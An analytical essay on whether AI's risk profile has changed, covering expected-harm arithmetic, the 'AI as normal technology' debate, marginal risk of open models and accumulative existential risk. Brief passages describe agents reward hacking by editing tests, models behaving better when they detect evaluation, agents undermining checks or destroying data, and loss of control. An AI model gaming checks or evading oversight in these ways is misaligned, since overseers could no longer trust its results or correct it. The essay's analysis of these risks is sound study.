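# Has the risk profile of AI changed, or only its capabilities?

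## What would count as a change in AI's risk profile

The risk profile of a technology consists of the hazards it poses, how likely each one is to do harm, how severe the harm would be and how far anyone could undo it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since 2022. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether this has created new kinds of danger or increased the scale of familiar ones.

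If only the scale of AI's risks has changed, regulators can keep their rules, trust the evidence they have and buy more of the defences that already work. If the kinds of danger have changed, a test that caught the faults of older systems may miss those of newer ones. There is no agreed way to check which has happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers of the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks, but largely leave the method open. The companies' own safety frameworks set capability thresholds and attach safeguards to each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that such thresholds measure the source of a risk rather than the risk itself.

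### Terms

Most of the systems in dispute are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers improve both through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, as when a programming agent edits the test instead of fixing the program.

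Capability is what a system can do when it tries or when someone directs it to. Propensity is how likely the system is to do something it is capable of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats capability, propensity and deployment setting as separate conditions for losing control of an AI system. For example, a model that can copy itself to another server, and has some tendency to do so, still needs access to one.

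The remaining terms come from the study of natural disasters. A hazard is a source of possible harm. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard harms those exposed to it, and severity is how much harm results. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) explains the scheme with a volcano. The eruption is the hazard, the people and buildings nearby are the exposure, and the lack of shelters or an evacuation plan is the vulnerability. If any of these three is missing, there is no risk.

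Exposure to AI is better understood as how often, and in how many settings, people or systems encounter a hazard, because one person may encounter the same faulty program a hundred times a day. Disaster researchers instead count the people and property in harm's way, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines exposure by how far an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it.

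Each component needs its own remedy. The textbook page *Risk Decomposition* gives the example of an icy road, where grit reduces the hazard, driving less reduces the exposure, and a seat belt reduces the vulnerability.

### Expected harm, and what it hides

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this to an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 broke risk into what can happen, how likely it is and what follows. Over a whole list of hazards this becomes a sum:

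Expected harm = Σᵢ (nᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ)

Here i indexes the hazards, nᵢ is the number of exposures to hazard i in a year, pᵢ is the probability that one exposure ends in harm, and sᵢ is the severity of that harm. Vulnerability has no separate symbol because it affects the other terms. For example, patching a computer lowers p, and keeping a good backup lowers s.

Murray and colleagues use nearly the same product. They multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the damage. For cyberattacks, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI can raise any of these terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes kinds of "uplift", the improvement in a person's performance at a harmful task when AI helps. Volume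 uplift means more attacks (n), efficacy uplift means a higher chance that each attack succeeds (p), and target uplift means that attackers can reach larger and better-defended victims, which mostly raises s.

Suppose people use an AI system one million times a year, and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one unit of harm, such as an error that wastes a day of somebody's work. The expected harm is 100 units a year. If people use the system ten times as much, it rises to 1,000 units. A different hazard, an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cause one million units of harm, also has an expected harm of 1,000 units a year.

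The small harms and the accident have the same expected loss but different risk profiles. If the small harms occur independently, their yearly total will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100 units, and a company can budget for that. The accident causes no loss in most years and a loss of a million units in the year it happens. There is a 99 per cent chance that ten years of records would contain no accident, and about a 90 per cent chance that a century of records would contain none. An incident database is therefore a good way to measure the small harms but close to useless for estimating the risk of the accident.

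PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* calls the risk from frequent, low-severity events extensive and the risk from rarer, high-severity events intensive. Some regulators treat intensive risk separately, so a low average risk does not make it acceptable. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

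### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is more of the same harm. The hazards stay the same but exposure to them rises, so harm grows roughly in proportion to use. Zanotti and colleagues stress that even a minimal hazard can carry a high risk, and end in disaster, when enough people are exposed to it.

An increase in the largest plausible loss is harder to see, because the type of hazard stays the same and average losses may barely change for years. For example, a fraudster who used to cheat households might become able to attack a bank's payment system. California's SB 53 addresses this part of the risk profile. According to Jackson and colleagues, it concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

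A risk profile can also gain new entries. An agent with a command line can delete a company's files, which a chat program that only returns text cannot do. Whether this hazard is new depends on how detailed the list is, because "an agent exceeds its task and destroys data" could be a recent entry of its own or part of the old entry "software destroys data". Jackson and colleagues find no objective criterion for when a set of risk scenarios is complete, even in cybersecurity, where the categories are comparatively mature. An argument over whether a hazard is new can therefore be an argument over labels, unless the parties say what the new entry would change in practice.

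*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes harms that occur because a model fails at something people want from harms that occur because it succeeds at something they do not want. Better models should reduce the first kind, such as a missed tumour on a scan, but they tend to increase the second, such as competent help for an attacker. If risk shifts from the first kind to the second, the risk profile has changed even if total risk has not, because progress in capability now increases total risk where it used to reduce it.

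The last change is a loss of the ability to correct errors. The formula does not capture this, because it treats every exposure as though the world had recovered from the one before. The system in the earlier example has ten million uses a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm in each. If its operators find and repair the fault within a day, the damage is about 3 units. If they never find it, the damage is 1,000 units every year. The hazard, the probability and the severity are the same in both cases. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists difficulty of reversal among the features to weigh when judging whether a risk is systemic.

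### Four senses of continuity

People who doubt that AI's risk profile has changed often say that AI risk is continuous with what came before. They can mean that present harms and future risks have the same causes, that present evidence predicts future risk, that present remedies will still work, or that change comes gradually. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

Even if a risk has the same cause as before, the same remedy may not work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper, applies the economics of employers who can check only part of what their employees do. In its model, reward hacking arises under any finite set of checks, and giving an agent more tools makes it worse unless the checks expand too. The remedy is therefore to expand the checks, especially where mistakes would do serious harm. The paper also conjectures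 that, past some threshold of capability, an agent may actively undermine improvements to the checks. The cause would be the same as in today's systems, but today's remedy would stop working. Nobody has shown that this threshold exists, but the conjecture only has to be coherent to show that the same cause doesn't guarantee the same remedy.

The same defence can work against very different causes of harm. An agent may delete a customer database because it misread an instruction or because a criminal has taken it over. An operator who never gave the agent permission to delete anything has guarded against both, so a new cause does not prove that old defences have failed.

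Evidence about a risk can become less reliable while the causes of the risk stay the same. Suppose a developer tests successive models for cheating and finds the rate falling. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If the newer models cheat less only when they detect a test, they will still cheat as often in ordinary use, and for the same reason.

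Gradual gains in AI capability can raise risk suddenly, so they are less reassuring than people often assume. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and an AI system helps with each. If every step has a 50 per cent chance, the whole attack succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Raising each step's chance to 60, 70 and then 80 per cent raises that figure to 8, 17 and 33 per cent. A criminal group that thinks the attack worth trying only at odds better than one in four would do nothing after the first two improvements and start attacking after the third. The number of attacks would jump from none to many, even though capability rose by the same amount each time. A forecaster who relied on the earlier record would have predicted no attacks. Jackson and colleagues make the same point more generally, writing that continuous improvements "can suddenly shift the probability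 distributions of associated risks".

The arithmetic assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. Most current risk models assume this too, but Jackson and colleagues think it is rarely justified, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

None of the four claims implies that AI is safe. Some people who see present and future risks as continuous expect many smaller harms to weaken institutions over time and lead to catastrophe.

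### Users, attackers and defences

In the five-step example, the jump came from a decision by the criminals, which a test of the AI system alone would not have revealed. This is the central point of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues write that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Harm occurs when people with a reason to misuse a capable model use it against a weak target. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly lists response (preventive and mitigating measures) as a determinant of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

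Capability and risk can therefore change separately. If a new model doubles the number of attempted break-ins, but defenders use it to repair their software and halve the success rate, expected harm stays the same. If a company connects an old model to its payment system, the company's risk profile changes even though the model hasn't changed. For the same reason, a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible, depends on what is available to attackers and defenders.

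Most existing risk models describe one likely attack against one fixed defence, so they poorly capture how attackers and defenders change tactics, both within a single intrusion and from month to month. Modellers can include this adaptation, which requires estimating many more quantities, or they can redo their models often. Participants in the workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

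The data are weak too. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, indicate that a capability exists but not how likely its use would be or how serious the consequences. Incidents are selectively reported, and public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. As attackers come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare against, and Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people for trials. Expert judgement fills some of the gaps, but experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to calibrate on.

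These are the views of a small group of specialists, most concerned with catastrophic misuse, who do not measure how large the errors are. Their point about checking is still hard to dispute. An insurer can compare a flood model with a record of past floods, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would create one.

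## The argument that AI poses the risks of any powerful technology

There is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, treat the long records of other technologies as the best guide available. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which both transformed society. They call AI "normal" because they think that people can keep it under control as a tool, that its effects will take decades to arrive, and that existing kinds of institution can deal with most of its dangers.

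The rival view is that AI will become superintelligent (far more capable than people at almost everything) and may then escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising, but doubt that this must give AI systems power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. People who expect greater capability to bring power concentrate on giving AI the right aims, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

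### From capability to harm

A new capability affects the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and organisations then decide whether to use them, and use spreads as firms reorganise their work and governments change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arise mainly in the later stages. A better model may be more hazardous, but no one is exposed to the hazard until people use the model.

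Each stage takes time. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, and the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied on the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

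Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They think the speed at which models improve matters less than most people suppose, because a long causal chain separates capability from impact and people can intervene at each link. To show that people don't always use the capabilities available to them, they cite ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. But the guide also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began selecting these models automatically, which suggests that a single product update can remove some barriers to adoption.

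Narayanan and Kapoor add in the guide that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. Most observers failed to foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users' mental health, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. They therefore claim continuity of causes and remedies and gradual change in the economy, but not that present evidence shows which harms will come next.

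### Safety outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about control focuses too much on two extremes. One is to train a model to have good aims (alignment) and then trust it to behave. The other is to have a person approve every action, which takes so long that approval tends to become a formality.

Safety engineers have many options in between. An agent that sorts invoices can have permission to read but not pay them, which computer-security specialists call least privilege. A circuit breaker can stop a system when it crosses a preset limit, as stock exchanges now do with trading after the Flash Crash of 2010. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible. These measures don't require a trustworthy model, and the guide says that controlling AI without aligning it does not "even seem particularly hard".

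Phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone by email into giving up a password, illustrates the argument for defences outside the model. An attacker searches social media for details about a company's employees, picks a target, asks a model for a persuasive email and later uses the stolen password. A marketing department might ask for a similar email. Only the attacker's software links the steps into a crime, so the model cannot tell the two requests apart. Safety therefore depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and against which defences, as well as on the model itself. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

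The example suits the argument because every request in it looks innocent. A model can refuse a request for help making a virus more contagious, because that request reveals more about its purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual attackers, but they consider them too brittle to stop determined ones.

A familiar defence can also keep working while harm rises. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of fraudulent emails, and AI lets fraudsters send ten times as many. The filter still blocks the same share, but ten times as many fraudulent emails reach people's inboxes. It would have to block 99.9 per cent to keep the number constant. So even where existing remedies still work, society may need much more of them.

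Narayanan and Kapoor rely on markets and regulators to prevent accidents by punishing careless companies. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This worked less well for social media, they argue, because social harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm, so companies faced little penalty for neglecting safety and regulators acted slowly. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media.

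They say the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which a system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They also point out that organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

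These trials catch only the faults that appear during the trial, so a system that behaved well until it had more access would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem because developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for it. Their argument depends on detection keeping pace with deception, and the history of electricity is no guide to whether it will.

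### Resilience and restriction

A government worried about dangerous models can try to limit who has them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation. It includes export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Examples are early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.

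"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling. A government would need ever harsher controls to keep such models scarce. If the government succeeded, many products would depend on a few models, and a single flaw could affect them all. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, exploited a similar uniformity in the 2000s when they spread through machines running Microsoft Windows.

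They admit that open models, which spread the means of defence if AI is a normal technology, would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and to be ready to change course. A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that their case against restriction does not extend to laws on harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

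Resilience is most useful when harm is frequent and people can repair it. RAND (2026), a research organisation, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread through the economy. Backups and practised repair teams would then become more useful every year, but they would do little against an event that destroyed the ability to make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, because their idea of resilience also includes making a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to cause harm at all.

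### Marginal risk

On this view, the case for restricting a model depends on what it adds to the dangers people already face. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older tools such as web search.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then describes how much of this harm occurs without open models and what already defends against it, before looking for evidence that open models add to the risk. Next she considers how easily defenders could adapt, and finally she states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases as they stood in early 2024.

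| Step | Automated bug-finding | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free bug-finding tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist, and people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 images |
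| Existing defences | Layered security, repairs and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models | Non-experts can use adapted open models to make images of specific people |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms and police can target distribution |
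| Assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in them, and the balance between attack and defence stays roughly stable | Released models remain in use, and private channels escape moderation |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in bug-finding but considerable risk in fake sexual images. They also examined seven earlier studies, on threats ranging from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. In biology, for example, the accurate information a model gives about a dangerous pathogen may also be on the internet, and two early studies had found that using a model gave no significant advantage over internet access. These gaps do not prove the six studies wrong or show that the added risk is zero.

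The method starts from a named threat, so it cannot account for dangers that nobody has yet thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It can show that a known hazard has grown, but not that AI poses no new ones.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose ten successive models each raise the expected harm from some kind of attack by 10 per cent over the previous one. An analyst who compares each release with the one before will find a small marginal risk every time, even though expected harm after the tenth release will be 2.6 times what it was at the start.

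*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a baseline that avoids this problem. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three senior scholars to help the state find an alternative. The resulting report advised policymakers to centre their decisions on marginal risk compared with earlier technologies such as search engines. Search engines do not become more dangerous with each new AI model, so small increases in AI risk add up in the comparison instead of going unnoticed.

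They did not advise waiting for harm to occur. Nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode, they wrote, to predict that it would do extensive harm. Evidence of harm was already clear for scams and fake sexual images, and inconclusive but growing for biological attacks and loss of control. They noted that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out a need for them. They recommended disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all of which would produce better evidence about marginal risk.

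The report shows the framework's influence but is not independent support for it, because Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of both documents and Narayanan reviewed the California draft.

### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged the "normal" thesis on safety, but he praised the original essay and found that its account of the economy fit much of the evidence. Three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to AI.

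Thompson then asks what would follow if the thesis were wrong. His main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. He writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, he argues that every general-purpose technology creates risks that are hard to foresee from earlier ones, but that AI is abnormal because its dangers are also emergent. He says they arise as models improve, without anyone designing them, and that even the developers do not know what they are. Kapoor and Narayanan read this as support for extraordinary rules that would let a government stop companies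 from selling products it considers too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a measure is extraordinary if it restricts an activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most, so a government that wanted to hold back dangerous capabilities would have to keep extending its controls.

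The fight over encryption is their example of where this can lead. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" through which it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The episode shows that controls on software can be burdensome and hard to sustain. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas the AI capabilities in dispute include ways to attack other people.

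Kapoor and Narayanan's closest precedent is automated bug-finding. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Symbolic execution engines work out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each possible path. Anyone could download these tools, which have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that language models require emergency powers if society adapted to that jump in capability without them.

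The precedent is good evidence that superhuman performance at one task need not cause disaster. But a fuzzer only reports that a program has crashed. Someone still has to work out whether the fault can be exploited, write the attack, choose a victim and avoid detection. An AI agent may help with all of these steps, and small gains at each step multiply, as in the five-step attack described earlier.

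Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early internet worms are a less comfortable comparison. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a short time the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset". Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders recovered through better operating systems, faster fixes and payments to people who reported flaws, without limiting who could own a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan add that government help with security might have reduced the damage. The case gives grounds for optimism about defences in the long run, but much less about the years before they catch up.

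They answer Thompson's point about unknown dangers by arguing that resilience helps wherever a risk comes from. That is true of backups, spare hospital capacity and competent emergency services. But somebody has to recognise a danger before they can build a more specific defence against it, such as checking orders for dangerous genetic material. Thompson's objection therefore still applies to any emergent hazard that calls for a specific defence.

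### The choice of comparison

The reply's examples also don't settle whether AI is comparable to the technologies they describe. Fuzzers, worms and encryption software did not plan how to do unfamiliar tasks or help build their own successors. If those abilities matter most, the history of earlier software is the wrong reference class, meaning the wrong set of past cases to use in forecasting AI's risks.

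Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. In the guide they add that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves. For example, a model that redesigned its own code would still need people to give it permissions, and more reasoning would not speed up a clinical trial. They say the thesis holds even if AI systems begin to improve themselves, but they concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. If they are wrong, they think they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

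Their use of history is not entirely consistent. The original essay dismisses numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk partly because no useful reference class exists, yet it bases its own expectations on a reference class of powerful technologies. They could answer that past cases can justify a default assumption without yielding a probability. That is reasonable for the pace of adoption, which historians have studied many times. It is weaker for catastrophe because, as with the rare accident in the earlier example, a record without disasters is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each of 20 comparable technologies had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global disaster, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none did.

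### When attackers do not have to wait

In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan concede a point that weakens the thesis as an account of misuse. Slow adoption explains why AI should change the labour market slowly, but an attacker can cause harm without retraining a workforce, satisfying a regulator or waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on the offence-defence balance (whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on society's ability to build resilience.

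Harm still comes through use, but an attacker may need very few steps to turn a capability into harm. Releasing an improved model can raise the risk of misuse within days. The guide's advice to worry less about the speed of progress therefore fits jobs much better than cyberattacks.

Defenders face delays that attackers avoid, because hospitals, schools and power companies have to buy tools, train staff and fit repairs around their daily work. The guide's example of slow modernisation is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology. If institutions take decades to adopt useful technology, they may be just as slow to adopt defensive technology. Slow diffusion therefore makes the misuse problem worse, even though it reduces the risk of sudden unemployment.

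Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain a few months at most, so governments should focus on defences instead. The value of a few months depends on who is defending. Suppose defenders get access to a powerful bug-finding model three months before attackers do. A software company that needs four months to repair its flaws would be exposed for one month instead of four, while a hospital that needs two years would be exposed for 21 months instead of 24. The hospital mainly needs money and staff, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, but the delay removes most of the danger for the company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention and say that, if done well, it could give defenders time to prepare.

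Biological attacks fit the bug-finding comparison less well. A model that finds a software flaw can also help repair it, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not make anyone immune. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the remaining obstacles, since an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These familiar remedies may work well, but they also restrict access, in this case to materials instead of models.

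Kapoor and Narayanan's statements about whether AI favours attackers or defenders in cybersecurity have shifted. In April 2025 they wrote that advances in automated bug-finding tend to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. By May 2026 they thought AI might upset the balance, as worms once had. In November 2026 the Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarising interviews in *WIRED*, reported Kapoor's view that AI could give attackers a temporary advantage in the next few years, because automated tools speed up the search for flaws and defences need time to adapt. A temporary advantage is compatible with AI being a normal technology, since attackers also had one in the early years of the internet. But while it lasts, Kapoor and Narayanan cannot oppose restrictions by arguing that these tools favour defenders. Their remaining objections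 are that restrictions impose heavy burdens and that the capabilities would spread within months anyway.

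## The argument that present harms can accumulate into catastrophe

Kapoor and Narayanan expect society to recover from AI's harms, as it did from the early internet worms. Other writers agree that many of the harms are familiar but doubt that recovery will keep pace with them. They fear a catastrophe in which fraud, surveillance, lost jobs and false information weaken institutions until nobody can repair the damage.

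This argument responds to a dispute between two groups of researchers. One group studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. The other studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from "real issues". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, objected that the focus on extinction implies that other harms are not happening or do not matter. Some on the other side were dismissive too. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh cites an interview in which Geoffrey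 Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, said that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious".

Researchers have since used survey experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Scarce attention would be a reason to compare the two kinds of risk, but it wouldn't settle which deserves more. Hospitals plan for both routine infections and earthquakes, although most will never experience a serious earthquake.

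Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the division into "near-term" and "long-term" camps was a mistake, because the two sets of concerns are connected. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone showed that the labels mix four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, when their effects will arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they would be. A recommendation algorithm, for example, fits neither camp because it is already in use but might change how people get their news for decades.

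The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* criticizes both the near-term and long-term approaches. People who study present harms tend to react after the damage is done, as they did with racial bias in the software that rates prisoners for parole. People who study human-level AI work with assumptions so broad that it is hard to tell what to do today. The effects of a technology are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear it is often too late to change them, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The article recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, which is sensible, but faster progress shortens the period when effects are predictable and can still be changed.

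In response to the 2023 statement, law professor Ryan Calo said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality and corrupting information. He was arguing for a focus on present harms. Kasirzadeh develops much the same idea into a theory of how an existential catastrophe could happen.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a single terrible event. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis and proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The two hypotheses make different assumptions and call for different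 responses.

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system with the wrong goals | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | The system quickly reaches everything that matters | Disruption spreads through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Growth | Each gain in resources helps the system gain more | Separate disruptions interact and make each other worse |
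| Failure of correction | Nothing is strong enough to stop the system | Each disruption leaves society less able to repair the next |
| Response | Central control of advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons | Many regulators who watch their own sectors and share data, as in finance |

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems trivial but the total does not. The comparison works only for harms that last. Carbon dioxide builds up because much of it stays in the air for centuries, whereas a bank can refund a scam victim within a week. The effects of lost trust in elections, or of a profession no longer training new members, last longer and so can build up.

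### A scenario for 2040

To show how the harms might combine, Kasirzadeh describes a world in 2040 where AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere. Propagandists use AI to tailor lies to each person, and everyone they fool becomes easier to fool again. Fake recordings are so common that rational public debate is almost impossible. People can't be sure that a message from a friend is real.

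Meanwhile, criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors, then use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to design more dangerous pathogens. Governments expand surveillance, and citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese one.

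Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other to restore order, while faulty AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make matters worse. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

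The trigger does not fit the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy one. The pathogens and the mass unemployment are not small harms either. The scenario better illustrates a weaker claim, that earlier damage makes a large shock harder to survive. This claim still matters for risk assessment because, in the expected-harm formula, frequent small harms can increase the severity of a rare large one, and an analyst who scores each hazard separately will miss the connection.

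The last step, from collapse to permanent collapse, is the hardest to defend. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

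Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and gives it no probability. She leaves open how to identify the critical thresholds and how to calculate the combined effect of small risks, and she calls for computer simulations of both. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair reply to people who take only the decisive hypothesis seriously, but it won't persuade a critic who thinks both are speculation. Such a critic might accept her fallback version, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

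### Losing influence without a collapse

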